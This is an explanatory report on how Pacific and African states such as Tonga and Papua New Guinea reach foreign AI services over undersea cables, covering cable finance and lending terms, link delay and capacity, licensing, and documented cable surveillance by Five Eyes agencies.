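# Undersea cables, digital-infrastructure finance and AI dependence in Pacific and African states

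## How a small state reaches an AI service abroad

Undersea cables are thin bundles of glass fibre that lie on the seabed and carry about 98 per cent of the data that moves between countries. They matter to artificial intelligence because the strongest AI models run in large data centres in a few countries, and people elsewhere use them remotely. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the question travels to one of those data centres, where a trained model works out a reply (a step called inference) and sends it back. If the user is in an island state, the question and reply travel nearly all the way by undersea cable.

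Few small states paid for the cables they depend on. Foreign governments, development banks and telecommunications companies financed, built or licensed most of them, and in recent years the funding and licences have often come with security conditions, which limit suppliers, partners, access or use on security grounds. Many of the documented cases are in the Pacific and Africa. These cases do not show how much of a state's dependence on foreign AI comes from the cable and how much comes from factors beyond it, such as chips, company policy and price.

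Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, is a useful example of the whole route because much of its paperwork is public. It is a peripheral state, meaning it hosts little advanced computing, owns few international cables and relies on others for both.

### From a ministry in Nuku'alofa to a model

Suppose an official in Nuku'alofa, Tonga's capital, uses a ministry phone to ask a chatbot to summarise a draft law. The ministry can forbid the use of chatbots on its phone at any time. The signal goes first to one of two national operators. Logistics Cluster, a humanitarian logistics group, describes Tonga Communications Corporation (TCC) as government-owned and Digicel Tonga as private. Digicel's ownership has since moved abroad. Converge Digest's *Tonga loses subsea cable connectivity* (2022) reported a deal for Telstra, an Australian telecommunications company, to buy Digicel's Pacific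 business in partnership with the Australian government for US$1.6 billion, plus up to US$250 million depending on results.

Both operators need a Tongan licence. Section 26 of Tonga's *Communications Act 2015* prohibits running a public network without one, punishable by a fine of up to 10,000 pa'anga or two years in prison. Section 38 lets the regulator suspend or revoke a licence, for instance when an operator has seriously broken the Act and has not fixed the breach within 20 business days. The state can therefore stop either operator's service, but only slowly, because the regulator must first give the operator at least 10 business days to comment and must weigh the effect on users.

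The operator passes the request to a cable landing station, the building where an undersea cable comes ashore and joins the national network. Tonga Cable Ltd runs Tonga's stations. The government owns 83 per cent of the company, and Digicel Tonga, which ultimately belongs to Telstra, owns the other 17 per cent.

From there the request can leave Tonga by one of two cables. The older one runs 827 km to Suva in Fiji, where it meets the Southern Cross network to Sydney. The newer one runs 405 km from the northern island group of Vava'u to a junction on Hawaiki, a 15,000 km cable that links Australia and New Zealand with the United States. Australia's foreign ministry declared the newer cable complete on 26 May 2026 in *Strengthening Tonga's connectivity* (DFAT, 2026). To use it, a request from the capital must first travel to Vava'u on a domestic cable, which an earthquake cut in June 2024.

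Tonga Cable owns the Vava'u cable branch, but HSC LP, a New Zealand partnership that belongs to BW Digital of Singapore, supervises its operation and supplies the network operations centre, from which engineers monitor the equipment. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) separates legal sovereignty (jurisdiction, compliance, formal ownership) from operational sovereignty, the ability to see the state of a system and act on it. Tonga has much legal sovereignty over this branch but less operational sovereignty. Niue, a smaller neighbour, was in a similar position in August 2026, when it received information about the cause of a disruption from its partners in the Manatua cable (Government of Niue, *Government Updates Public on Internet Service Disruption*, 2026).

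Tonga's second cable also depends on an American licence. The cable is a branch of Hawaiki, which lands in American Samoa, Hawaii and Oregon, so Hawaiki's US company needed a landing licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, to attach it. The company applied in December 2024, and the FCC agreed a year later, on terms set out in its *Actions Taken Under Submarine Cable Landing License Act* (2025). The company and its Singaporean parent must keep to a September 2025 commitment letter and to a 2022 agreement between the company and the US Departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense. If they breach either, the FCC has grounds to declare the authorisation terminated. Tonga Cable is not a licensee, because it owns no part of the trunk, so Tonga relies on other parties to keep their promises to the US government. The FCC is unlikely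 to use this power against a cable that Australia and New Zealand paid for.

From the trunk, a request goes to a cloud region, a cluster of data centres that one company runs in one area, and then to the model provider, which may be the same company. The provider might answer from Sydney or send the request on to the United States. Either firm can close an account, and the provider decides which countries to serve. Tongan law hardly applies here, because section 26 covers the carriage of communications, and a foreign company that only answers questions seems to need no Tongan licence. The law of the provider's home state does apply. Baldoni and Di Luna (2025), in *Sovereignty in the digital era*, point out that the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities with a judicial order request data that US cloud companies hold at home or abroad, without necessarily telling the government of the country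 the data came from. They add that, since a 2023 revision of China's counterespionage law, Chinese cloud companies must cooperate with Chinese intelligence agencies on request.

### Access, audit and surveillance

A cable deal can change a state's position in AI in three respects.

Access means which AI services people in the state can use, how well those services work, and who can take them away. A failure or refusal at any point on the route stops the answer from reaching the user. Baldoni and Di Luna list cyberattacks, export bans, hostile takeovers and companies' decisions about profit as possible causes. They also include the personal beliefs of a single executive. Elon Musk, for example, declined a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink satellite coverage for an operation against the Russian fleet in Crimea.

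Audit means testing or inspection of a system by someone other than its supplier. How fully a state can audit an AI service depends almost entirely on the far end of the route, and cable ownership makes little difference. An official can test a foreign model by sending it questions through its API, the interface through which software sends requests to the provider's computers, but this reveals only the model's answers, not its training data or logs. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's servers, so a state with enough hardware could inspect it at home.

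Surveillance means who can observe the traffic. Here it matters what the observer can see at each point. Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, recorded nearly 10,000 sessions with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Qwen family. Encryption hid the text, but the size, direction and timing of the packets stayed visible. The researchers first picked out the stages of a session (the opening handshake, the prompt, the wait and the reply) in unencrypted traffic from a server they ran themselves, and then found the same structure in the encrypted traffic of the commercial services. Someone with a tap at a landing station could probably work out that a ministry was using an AI service, when, and roughly how heavily, without reading a word. The provider can read everything, because ordinarily a model has to work on the decrypted text. (Whether states do tap cables, and under what law,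 is a separate matter with its own evidence from 2013 onwards.)

Encryption protects well against surveillance on the cable but does not secure access. Baldoni and Di Luna make the same point about untrusted suppliers in general, arguing that a customer can protect confidentiality with cryptography but will find it much harder to reduce the risk that the supplier stops supplying.

### What AI needs from the link

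Two properties of a link matter, delay and capacity.

Light in glass covers about 200,000 km a second, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. For a fibre route of length L, the shortest possible round trip is

delay = 2L / 200,000 km/s

so 10,000 km of fibre adds 0.1 seconds, or 100 milliseconds (ms). From Nuku'alofa to Sydney through Fiji is a little over 4,000 km, which gives about 40 ms. From Vava'u to Oregon is roughly 9,000 km even in straight lines, or 90 ms. Real cables wander and equipment adds a little more.

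A geostationary satellite, the older kind that stays above one spot on the equator at about 35,800 km, is much slower. The question and the answer must each travel up and down, about 143,000 km in total, which takes nearly half a second at the speed of light. A new secure connection normally needs three round trips before any reply arrives: one to open the connection, one to agree on encryption, and one for the question itself. Those three trips take 0.3 seconds over 10,000 km of fibre and about 1.4 seconds by geostationary satellite.

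Network delay hardly matters for a written summary, since the model itself may take several seconds, but it does matter for speech. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) breaks down the delay for a voice assistant that should start to reply within about a second: 150 to 300 ms to work out that the speaker has finished and what was said, about 500 ms for the model to begin its answer, and 100 to 200 ms for the synthetic voice. If network delay is additional to these figures, it can be at most 250 ms, which is enough for a long cable but not for a geostationary satellite link.

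Satellite delay would add little to the running time of some AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps. Nguyen and colleagues gave a coding agent one human request, and it produced 24 prompts in 900 seconds. Even if each prompt needed three round trips by geostationary satellite, the delay would add up to about 34 seconds, under 4 per cent of the running time. An agent that clicks through web pages is more sensitive to the link, mainly because of what it has to upload.

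Koneva, García Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Large Language Models as the Next Challenging Internet Traffic Source*, put 1,000 school mathematics questions to seven models and counted the bytes in each exchange. Meng and Li (2026), in *Sema*, measured the data sent for speech and for the screenshots that a computer-using agent sends to its model at every step. For live video, the figure is the standard people expect when calling each other, which *Coordinated Networking for On-Device Agent-Augmented Real-Time Communication* (2026) puts above 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s), with less than 150 ms of delay per frame. The time and capacity columns below are calculated by division, and the capacity column uses the 20 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) at which Tonga's first cable was configured to start.

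| What moves | Data | Time on a 5 Mbit/s line | What 20 Gbit/s could carry | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A text question and its answer | 7.6 KB | 12 ms | 330,000 a second | Koneva and colleagues |
| Three seconds of speech | 12 KB | 19 ms | 210,000 a second | Meng and Li |
| One screenshot | 700 KB | 1.1 s | 3,600 a second | Meng and Li |
| Live video | 10 Mbit/s | does not fit | 2,000 streams | *Coordinated Networking for On-Device Agent-Augmented Real-Time Communication* |

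Tonga's first cable, at its starting capacity, could carry three text questions a second from every person in the country. This estimate is based on short mathematics questions, and a program that resends the whole conversation with each question uses more data, but there is a lot of spare capacity. Documents need more data than text questions. The plain text of a hundred-page law is perhaps 300 KB, while a 10 MB scan of it takes 16 seconds to upload at 5 Mbit/s.

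For AI agents and video, the bottleneck is usually the upload speed of the user's own connection. Meng and Li found that on a 5 Mbit/s uplink, sending the screenshot took more than 60 per cent of the time an agent needed for each action. They propose sending a 3 to 5 KB description of the screen instead, which barely reduced accuracy in simulation. AI video assistants also depend on the uplink, because the user sends high-bitrate video and receives low-bitrate audio and text (*Artic*, 2026). Most networks are designed for heavier traffic in the other direction. Ericsson (2026), which sells network equipment and has a commercial interest in traffic growth, models a scenario in which uplink traffic triples between 2025 and 2031. Generative AI traffic is still small. IEEE ComSoc's *Ericsson's Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* puts its share of mobile data on one measured network at 0.31 per cent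 in autumn 2026, up from 0.06 per cent 18 months earlier.

A state with one working cable already has enough bandwidth for most of what a ministry would do with a chatbot. A second cable provides a backup if the first breaks, and some extra capacity for video and AI agents.

### What satellites change

Low-orbit satellites remove most of the delay problem. SpaceX's Starlink satellites orbit at around 550 km, so travel up to the satellite and back down adds only about 7 ms per round trip. The rest of the delay depends on how far away the signal returns to earth. If it lands in another country, a ministry's request goes from a dish on its roof to the satellite and bypasses both the national operator and the cable landing station. The request may still cross an ocean by cable afterwards.

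Capacity is the weaker point of satellite connections, because many users share each satellite. After a volcanic eruption broke Tonga's cable in January 2022, operators restored telephone service by satellite (mostly of the older kind), but broadband did not return until the cable was repaired, as iTnews' *Digicel lights up repaired Tonga cable* reported.

Access by satellite also depends on licences. When Tonga's domestic cable failed in 2024, people on the outer islands turned to Starlink dishes they had bought and registered abroad. Ten days into the outage, the government had Starlink switch them off because the company held no Tongan licence. "The law cannot be put aside just because you have slow internet," the prime minister said (Islands Business, *Regulator disrupts Starlink services during Tonga's ongoing communications crisis*). He also wanted to know whether Starlink would open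 a local office with staff. Starlink then received a six-month permit under a section of the 2015 Act that allows exemptions (Noonsite, *Tonga*), and a full licence in January 2025 (Noonsite, *Tonga*, 2025).

The user buys a dish and pays Starlink a subscription. In 2024 the Tongan government also planned to charge each owner a spectrum fee of 200 pa'anga (about US$85), but did not make clear whether it was annual. The state bears a less visible cost when customers pay Starlink instead of TCC or Tonga Cable, both of which it owns or mostly owns. Control over disconnection also moves to an American company, which followed Tonga's instruction in 2024 but can turn off every dish in the country without consulting the government.

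### Who builds cables, who pays and who owns the capacity

Four companies build most long-distance cables: Alcatel Submarine Networks (ASN) of France, SubCom of the United States, NEC of Japan, and HMN Tech of China, known until about 2020 as Huawei Marine Networks. The work takes specialised factories and ships, and each cable needs a powered repeater every 80 to 100 km to boost the light. With so few builders, a rule that excludes one noticeably reduces the number of bidders.

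Consortia of telecommunications companies used to pay for most cables. Hyperscalers, companies such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon that run very large data centres, now provide a growing share of the money, so the firms that host AI services are also paying for more of the cables used to reach them. TeleGeography, a research firm, finds hyperscaler investment in 80 per cent of trans-Pacific routes due to enter service between 2024 and 2027, and in 77 per cent of those in Oceania. Hawaiki had a private owner but needed large buyers, and SAMENA Council's *Hawaiki subsea cable ready for service* lists Amazon's cloud business among its anchor customers, along with Vodafone, American Samoa's operator and New Zealand's research network.

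Places with few customers rely on public money. The World Bank, the Asian Development Bank and TCC funded Tonga's first cable, which Alcatel-Lucent, then ASN's parent, supplied, according to PacNOG's *Tonga submarine fibre cable*. Australia gave A$35.6 million and New Zealand A$19 million for the second, according to *Expanding digital connectivity in Tonga via a second international undersea cable* (2026), from the Australian Infrastructure Financing Facility for the Pacific (AIFFP), which makes grants and loans. That comes to about A$135,000 per kilometre, against US$20,000 for Hawaiki, whose 15,000 km cost US$300 million. The budgets may not cover the same things, but a short branch will look expensive per kilometre because the ship has to sail to Tonga however little cable it lays.

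Owners usually divide a cable by fibre pair, two glass strands that each carry traffic in one direction. They can split a pair into wavelengths, separate colours of light, and sell or lease those, often for the life of the cable. How much a pair carries depends largely on the equipment on shore. Tonga's first cable has a single pair designed for 320 Gbit/s, of which the owners initially activated 20. The Vava'u branch has two pairs and starts with two wavelengths of 200 Gbit/s each, one to the United States and one to New Zealand. Some cables also have an open-access rule, which requires the owner to sell capacity to all operators on equal terms. Such a rule can bind Tonga Cable at home, but beyond the junction with Hawaiki its traffic travels on a trunk that others own.

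## 2006 to 2016: the first cables and their lenders

Open-access rules entered cable finance largely because of SAT-3/WASC (SAT-3), a cable that had no such rules. It runs 14,350 km from Portugal down the west coast of Africa and lands in nine African countries. It opened in April 2002, and six years later it was still the only undersea fibre cable serving most of sub-Saharan Africa.

Thirty-six companies, mostly telecommunications operators, shared the cost of SAT-3 and its extension to Asia, which their 1999 agreement put at US$595 million. Each member sold the capacity in its own country. Other operators could buy a fixed amount for the life of the cable, or lease some for a shorter time at a higher price, but the members decided how much to offer and what to charge.

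The members had little reason to sell much capacity to outsiders, as Jagun (2008) explains in *The Case for "Open Access" Communications Infrastructure in Africa*. They had paid for the whole cable at the start, so a sale to an outsider brought in a little extra cash and helped a competitor. In most of the countries, the member was a state-owned operator that ran the landing station and had a monopoly on international traffic. A rival had to go through it to get capacity, connect at the station and send anything abroad.

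Jagun's co-researchers collected prices in Angola, Cameroon, Ghana and Senegal and interviewed operators, regulators and officials. The table gives monthly wholesale prices for the three countries where the researchers could get them. The comparison is rough because cable and satellite links differ in quality.

| Country and link | Cable, early price | Cable, 2006–2007 | Satellite, 1 Mbit/s, 2006–2007 |
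|---|---|---|---|
| Angola, 1 Mbit/s | about US$20,000 | US$14,400 | US$3,500–12,000 |
| Cameroon, 2 Mbit/s | US$12,500 | US$4,400–7,500 | from US$2,000 |
| Ghana, 2 Mbit/s | US$12,000 | US$4,010–12,000 | US$5,500 |

Angola's operator cut its price twice in four years, mainly under political pressure, but satellite was still often cheaper. At the reduced cable price, the 10 Mbit/s that live video with an AI assistant needs would have cost US$144,000 a month. In Ghana, members of the internet providers' association paid US$4,010, other internet providers US$8,000 and everyone else US$12,000. The researchers found no cost that explained the difference and attributed it to lobbying.

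Cameroon shows what competition did. The state operator, Camtel, advertised cable capacity in 2003 but connected no wholesale customer until 2005. Satellite companies cut their prices by about 35 per cent anyway, and when they undercut the cable, Camtel cut its own price by more than 40 per cent. (Part of the fall in satellite prices came from a weaker dollar.)

Senegal complicates the argument against monopoly. Sonatel carried all the country's international traffic, yet capacity grew about thirtyfold in five years, from 42 Mbit/s to 1.24 Gbit/s, and the price of calls abroad fell from at least US$0.74 a minute to about US$0.24. Jagun does not attribute the whole fall in prices to the cable, because new operators and grey-market phone services were also appearing in all four countries at the time.

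### Open access as a loan condition

Development banks took up the complaint about SAT-3 while the next cables were still being planned. EASSy, which runs up the east coast from South Africa to Sudan, opened in 2010. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector arm, and four other development lenders put about US$70 million into the West Indian Ocean Cable Company (WIOCC), through which smaller African operators jointly own a share of EASSy. In return, WIOCC had to sell capacity to any licensed operator, shareholder or not, without discriminating on price. The condition did not bind the larger operators that own parts of EASSy directly, so the lenders were relying on WIOCC's sales to bring down everyone's prices.

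IFC has kept to this approach. IFC's *Connecting Africa to the World* describes open-access networks as a focus of its telecommunications lending and reports a later US$20 million loan to WIOCC. WIOCC has since attracted American money too.

ACE, a cable led by France Télécom (now Orange), opened in December 2012 and runs from France down Africa's west coast. The World Bank paid for Liberia and Sierra Leone, neither of which had an undersea cable, to join it. Each government had to put its share and its landing station into a company that would serve all licensed operators on equal terms. Unequal access had been the most harmful part of the SAT-3 arrangement. The Bank also pressed Sierra Leone to end its state monopoly on international traffic.

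Tonga's first cable, which opened in 2013, followed the same pattern. The World Bank and the Asian Development Bank gave grants, and Tonga Cable was to sell wholesale capacity to both national operators on the same terms. The World Bank's grant also paid for advice on telecommunications law and regulation, and Tonga passed its Communications Act in 2015.

Hjort and Poulsen (2019), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, studied whether the new cables made people better off. They compared people who lived very close to a country's main land network with people who lived further away, before and after a new undersea cable arrived. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path, any gap that opened between them after the cable landed was its effect. They found that employment rose by 3 to 13 per cent, depending on the survey, including among less educated workers.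 Night-time light, a stand-in for income, also rose.

David Roodman, an economist, reanalysed the data behind this result in a 2024 comment. He found that most of the effects weakened or disappeared when he located the survey villages differently, or allowed for a change of satellite at the end of 2009 that altered the light readings. He also objected to defining "very close" as within 500 metres, because most of the surveys do not record locations that precisely. The evidence that cables lowered wholesale prices is stronger than the evidence that they created jobs.

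### How a Chinese tied loan works

China's lending for telecommunications networks in the same years followed a different procedure. The main lender was the Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank), a state-owned bank that carries out government policy. Hubbard (2007), in *Aiding Transparency*, pieced together its concessional loans, meaning loans on easier terms than the market's, from Chinese-language official sources. They go through these steps:

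1. The borrowing government applies to Eximbank.
2. Eximbank evaluates the project and makes a recommendation to China's Ministry of Commerce.
3. If the ministry accepts it, the two governments sign a framework agreement.
4. The borrowing government signs a loan agreement with Eximbank for the particular project.
5. The Chinese contractor sends its invoices to the local agency in charge, which passes them to its own government with a progress report.
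6. The government asks Eximbank to release the money, and Eximbank pays the contractor.
7. The government repays Eximbank with interest.

The Chinese bank pays a Chinese company, and the borrower receives the network and owes the debt. This is a tied loan, which the borrower must spend on suppliers from the lender's country. The purpose was explicit in 2004 advice to Chinese firms, published in a state newspaper, to buy from China "as much equipment, technology and services as possible". World Bank projects, by contrast, normally put large contracts out to international tender.

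Hubbard calculated an average interest rate of 2.85 per cent over 15.5 years for the twelve loans whose terms he could find. He also identified 28 loan agreements signed between 1995 and 2007. Six of them, worth about US$96 million in total, were for telecommunications, all in Africa. One was meant to raise telephone subscriptions in Eritrea from 1.5 to 6.5 per cent of the population. The Chinese government announced that the project would also promote China's high-tech exports.

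Undersea cables became an explicit part of this policy in 2015. China had announced its Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of infrastructure across Asia, Europe and Africa, in 2013, and its communications branch, the Digital Silk Road, followed two years later. *‘Friendshoring’ the seabed* (Bashfield and Strating, 2026) traces the Digital Silk Road to an action plan from three Chinese government bodies, which included a call to "plan transcontinental submarine optical cable projects". Cybersecurity and advanced technology were added later. The paper also reports other scholars' doubts that the Digital Silk Road was ever a coherent master plan. The best-documented Pacific cable from this period supports those doubts, because Papua New Guinea signed the loan for it two years before joining the Belt and Road.

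### Papua New Guinea's domestic cable

Papua New Guinea's Treasury borrowed US$229 million from China Eximbank for the Kumul cable on 6 July 2016, during the prime minister's state visit to China. The 5,457 km domestic network links the capital with fourteen coastal provinces and connects to Indonesia at Jayapura. The loan had a fixed rate of 2 per cent and a 21-year term, with no repayments for the first six and a half years, according to *China Eximbank provides $229.1 million preferential buyer’s credit for Kumul Submarine Cable* by AidData, a research lab at the US university William & Mary. The loan covered 85 per cent of a US$270 million contract with Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, which finished the work in August 2020.

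The Treasury lent the money on to PNG DataCo, the state company that sells wholesale capacity. DataCo's debt is in the local currency, the kina, at an exchange rate fixed in 2016, so the Treasury appears to bear the loss if the kina falls. The Treasury has already eased DataCo's terms once because of what the company could afford, in December 2021, more than a year before the first instalment to Eximbank fell due.

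AidData also repeats a claim, with no supporting calculation, that Huawei's contract was overpriced by 30 to 50 per cent. The contract works out at about US$49,000 per kilometre, well over twice the figure for Hawaiki, but Kumul has many more landings for its length, and each one adds cost. An open tender would have provided a market price for comparison.

Kumul's benefits to users are hard to separate from those of the Coral Sea Cable to Sydney, for which Australia paid most of the cost. DataCo says the price of wholesale capacity fell 96 per cent, from US$1,300 per Mbit/s a month in 2014 to US$54 at the start of 2020. By then the Coral Sea Cable was just coming into use and Huawei had not finished Kumul. Kumul can hardly explain much of the fall, since it was unfinished and carries domestic traffic. Its planned reach was 55 per cent of the population, according to APNIC's *Talking underwater*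 (2019).

Lower wholesale prices did not reach phone users, at least at first. *Kumul Submarine Cable Network Project* (2024), a case study by the Institute of National Affairs, a think tank in Port Moresby, found no effect on mobile prices by March 2021. DataCo and the regulator disagreed about pricing, and local internet providers generally found satellite cheaper. The study also raises the possibility that DataCo was using income from the Australian-backed cable to support the Chinese-financed one. If so, customers who paid for a connection to Sydney were also helping to repay Eximbank. The think tank was not a neutral observer, because it wrote the study for a programme against what it calls "corrosive capital", mainly from China, but it criticises the local companies and the regulator over pricing as much as the lender.

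### What each lender asked for

Papua New Guinea has not published the loan agreement, and AidData took the terms from World Bank debt records. The best guide to what else the agreement may contain is *How China Lends* (Gelpern, Horn and colleagues, 2021), which examines 100 contracts between Chinese state lenders and borrowers in 24 countries. None was from Papua New Guinea, but the wording varied little from country to country. For comparison, the study uses 142 loans from other lenders to Cameroon, the only developing country the researchers knew of that had published all its foreign project loans. The table compares the 76 Eximbank contracts with the 104 from multilateral lenders such as the World Bank and the African Development Bank. Most of these loans were not for telecommunications.

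| Term in the contract | China Eximbank | Multilateral lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality clause of some kind | 43% | 39% |
| Repayment secured on future income, usually through a special bank account | 22% | 1% |
| Promise to keep the loan out of joint debt relief | 81% | none |
| Default to another lender counts as default | 100% | 11% |
| Lender can demand full repayment after certain changes of law or policy | 77% | none |

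The two groups differ more than the first row shows, because the multilateral clauses are narrow. The Islamic Development Bank's, for example, covers the bank's own documents and correspondence. Eximbank's standard clause makes the borrower keep every term of the loan secret unless the law requires disclosure.

This secrecy was fairly new. Hubbard wrote in 2007 that China did not stop borrowers from revealing terms. *How China Lends 2.0*, by Gelpern, Haddad and colleagues, examines a larger collection of 371 contracts. Only 2 per cent of the Eximbank contracts from before 2014 bound the borrower to secrecy, compared with 82 per cent of those from 2015 to 2025. Papua New Guinea signed in 2016, so its contract probably has the clause. The clause could be avoided, since Mongolia's Eximbank loans after 2016 do not have it. It also allows disclosure that the law requires, so a parliament could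 in principle legislate to publish the terms.

Western-led cable finance could also be secretive. Jagun's *The case for Open Access communications infrastructure in Africa* (2008), a second paper from the SAT-3 research, reports that the cable's owners treated their agreement as commercially confidential, so even the size of each company's investment was uncertain.

Espionage hardly figures in the history of these early cables. Campaigners for open access to SAT-3 wanted fair competition, lower prices and a route for landlocked countries. The development banks set conditions on who could buy capacity on EASSy, ACE and Tonga's cable, and on what terms. Eximbank wanted Chinese suppliers and a good chance of repayment. Bashfield and Strating write that many governments gave cable security a low priority after the Cold War until about 2015, when Chinese companies became prominent builders.

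Gelpern and colleagues coded their contracts for 100 features, in groups that run from interest to governing law, and no group covers who may enter a landing station or inspect traffic. That is only weak evidence, because they were studying debt. Terms about access to a network would more likely be in the construction and maintenance contracts, which they did not have. It also says nothing about what Huawei's engineers could do in practice. (The data centre that Huawei built for the government in Port Moresby offers better evidence, because specialists examined it.)

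One kind of commercial clause could also affect a borrower's security choices. Under a 2010 loan from China Development Bank, the other big Chinese policy lender, Ecuador's government defaults if it singles out a Chinese company for unfavorable treatment. A ban on one Chinese network supplier would seem to count. Gelpern and colleagues found similar wording in about half of the bank's contracts. Eximbank's standard clause is narrower and applies when a change of law or policy makes it impossible for either side to carry out the agreement.

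They found few cases of lenders using such powers, but threatening to use them has worked at least once. When a new government in Argentina tried to cancel two Chinese-financed dams on environmental grounds, China Development Bank warned that it could cancel a separate US$2 billion railway loan, and the government soon backed down.

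## 2013 to 2020: evidence on who can read the traffic

Most public evidence about interception on modern cables dates from June 2013 onwards. That month Edward Snowden, a former contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of secret files. An eavesdropper can collect both the content of a message, such as the text of an email or the sound of a call, and its metadata, meaning who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where.

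### American and British access to cables

In *FAA 702 Operations*, a training slide from April 2013, the NSA told its analysts to use two kinds of collection. "Upstream" took communications from fibre cables and other infrastructure as the data flowed past, while "PRISM" took them from American internet companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Skype.

The NSA described PRISM as collection "directly from the servers" of the companies. The Benton Institute's *The NSA slide you haven’t seen* notes that many of the companies disputed this. A later description by the board that advises the White House on privacy and intelligence supports them. According to Fortune (2023), the board describes the method as forcing a provider to hand over a person's communications. The result is much the same for the person under surveillance, since the agency gets the content.

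On 21 June 2013 the Guardian reported on files describing an operation called Tempora, in which GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, intercepted cables carrying data in and out of the country. Rappler reported that GCHQ had tapped more than 200 cables and could process data from at least 46 at a time. It could store the data for up to 30 days, according to HuffPost UK's *GCHQ Secretly Accessed Fibre-Optic Cables For Phone And Internet Spying*. GCHQ would not comment on intelligence matters but insisted that it was "scrupulous" in keeping to the law. Britain had also intercepted cable traffic in the First World War, when, according to Bashfield and Strating, it cut German cables and pushed German traffic onto networks it controlled. That is how it uncovered the Zimmermann telegram, Germany's offer of an alliance to Mexico.

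The British government neither confirmed nor denied Tempora by name, but it had to defend its interception law in court. In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found unanimously in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* that the bulk interception regime had violated the right to privacy (*UK surveillance regime*, 2021). The faults the judges listed included the absence of independent authorisation. They did not rule out bulk interception itself, and Britain had already replaced the law with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016.

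The ruling matters to West Africa because two of the region's cables, Glo-1 and WACS, come ashore in south-west England. In 2023, the same court held in *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* that people living abroad can also complain about British interception, because the interception takes place in Britain. A Nigerian official whose email crosses Glo-1 therefore has a legal remedy in principle, but would find it hard to discover that the email had been intercepted.

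Another Snowden file, more directly relevant to small states, is a 2010 certification approved by the US surveillance court and published by the Washington Post in 2014. It listed 193 foreign governments about which the NSA could collect information. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the closest US intelligence partners, were not on the list. The certification shows that the NSA had permission to collect this information, but is not evidence that it spied on all 193 governments.

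### New Zealand's collection from its neighbours

These four countries and the United States form the Five Eyes, an alliance that shares intercepted communications and divides the world among its members for surveillance. New Zealand's share includes the South-West Pacific. In March 2015 The Intercept (2015) and the New Zealand Herald published Snowden files on New Zealand's agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB). The GCSB's targets included Tonga, Samoa, Fiji, Vanuatu, Solomon Islands, Kiribati, Nauru and Tuvalu, all friendly with New Zealand.

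An anonymous New Zealand intelligence source told the Herald that the GCSB monitored Pacific ministers, senior officials, international organisations and non-government groups. The agency declined to comment on operations and said everything it did was authorised and subject to independent oversight. Its acting chief, Una Jagose, denied that the agency was filling gaps in American surveillance, according to DW's *Snowden papers cause stir in New Zealand* (2015).

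The collection described in the files came mainly from satellites. The GCSB's station at Waihopai, in the South Island, intercepted signals from the satellites carrying the islands' international traffic. In an internal quarterly report, GCSB (2009) recorded that a new cable, laid in a month, had joined Samoa and American Samoa to Hawaii and raised their capacity about fortyfold, to 1 Gbit/s. New Zealand's military had tracked the cable ship. "Unfortunately," the agency wrote, it had already lost access to Samoan links, and it expected all but some backup links to go off the air by the end of the year.

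The cable took most of Samoa's traffic out of New Zealand's reach but brought it ashore in American territory, where US law applies to the operators. The published files do not show whether an American agency collected it there. According to the Herald, Samoa, Vanuatu, Fiji and Tonga were the only Pacific island states with cables by 2015, and the others still used satellites that Waihopai monitored. The GCSB was also working on access to cables, and minutes of a June 2009 meeting at the NSA mention raising the priority of that work.

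A cable did not protect local phone networks from surveillance. In the same quarterly report, the GCSB described working with its Australian counterpart to keep up with an operator that was adding mobile masts around Honiara, the capital of Solomon Islands. It also noted which mobile company Fiji's government and military preferred. Many calls on these networks would never have left the country. Kiribati was then insisting that Digicel manage any new network from within Kiribati, while Digicel wanted to run it from Fiji to save money, and the company postponed its launch.

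New Zealand shared what it collected through XKEYSCORE, an NSA system for searching intercepted messages, and depended on American systems to read its own material. According to the Herald, a GCSB manager complained at the 2009 meeting that a fifth of the agency's analysts had no access to key NSA databases and that some therefore could not query New Zealand data.

An official inquiry later confirmed the central claim. Cheryl Gwyn, the inspector-general who oversaw New Zealand's intelligence agencies, reported in *GCSB intelligence activity in relation to the South Pacific, 2009-2015* that the agency did gather signals intelligence in the region, including from satellites. She found that it had legal authority to do so and had broken the rules only twice, inadvertently.

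Gwyn also corrected a 2015 New Zealand Herald report that Waihopai by then kept everything it intercepted, a practice called "full take". According to the Herald's account of the inquiry, the agency did use full take, but only on satellite links it thought likely to carry something useful. Staff searched the data for particular phone numbers or email addresses. Unfiltered data might be kept for only a few minutes, while filtered data could be kept for years, and the agency had shared both kinds with its partners. The New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties' *IGIS report ignores morality of NZ spying in South Pacific* called the inquiry a whitewash.

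"Lawful" here means lawful in New Zealand. The law then barred the agency from collecting the communications of New Zealand citizens. This protected people in the Cook Islands, Niue and Tokelau because they hold New Zealand citizenship. Tongans and Samoans without that citizenship had no equivalent protection.

### The African Union headquarters

China paid for and built the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which opened in January 2012. Six years later, the French newspaper Le Monde reported that the building's servers had been copying their contents to Shanghai every night. By its account, the organisation's technicians noticed in January 2017 that the network was busiest between midnight and two in the morning, when the offices were empty. The African Union then acquired its own servers and turned down a Chinese offer to configure them. A later search found microphones in desks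 and walls.

The newspaper relied on unnamed sources inside the African Union. The organisation has not published server logs or a technical report, so outsiders cannot check the story. China's ambassador to the African Union called it absurd, and Moussa Faki Mahamat, who headed the organisation's commission, called it false during a visit to Beijing. Paul Kagame, the Rwandan president and the organisation's chairman that year, said he knew nothing of any spying but wished Africans had put up the building themselves.

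The denials carry limited weight because the African Union had strong reasons not to quarrel with the donor of its headquarters. But the story relies on unnamed sources and remains a detailed allegation. Huawei, which had supplied some of the building's equipment, denied that any leak had come from its technology. In May 2019 the African Union signed a new agreement with Huawei on cloud computing and artificial intelligence.

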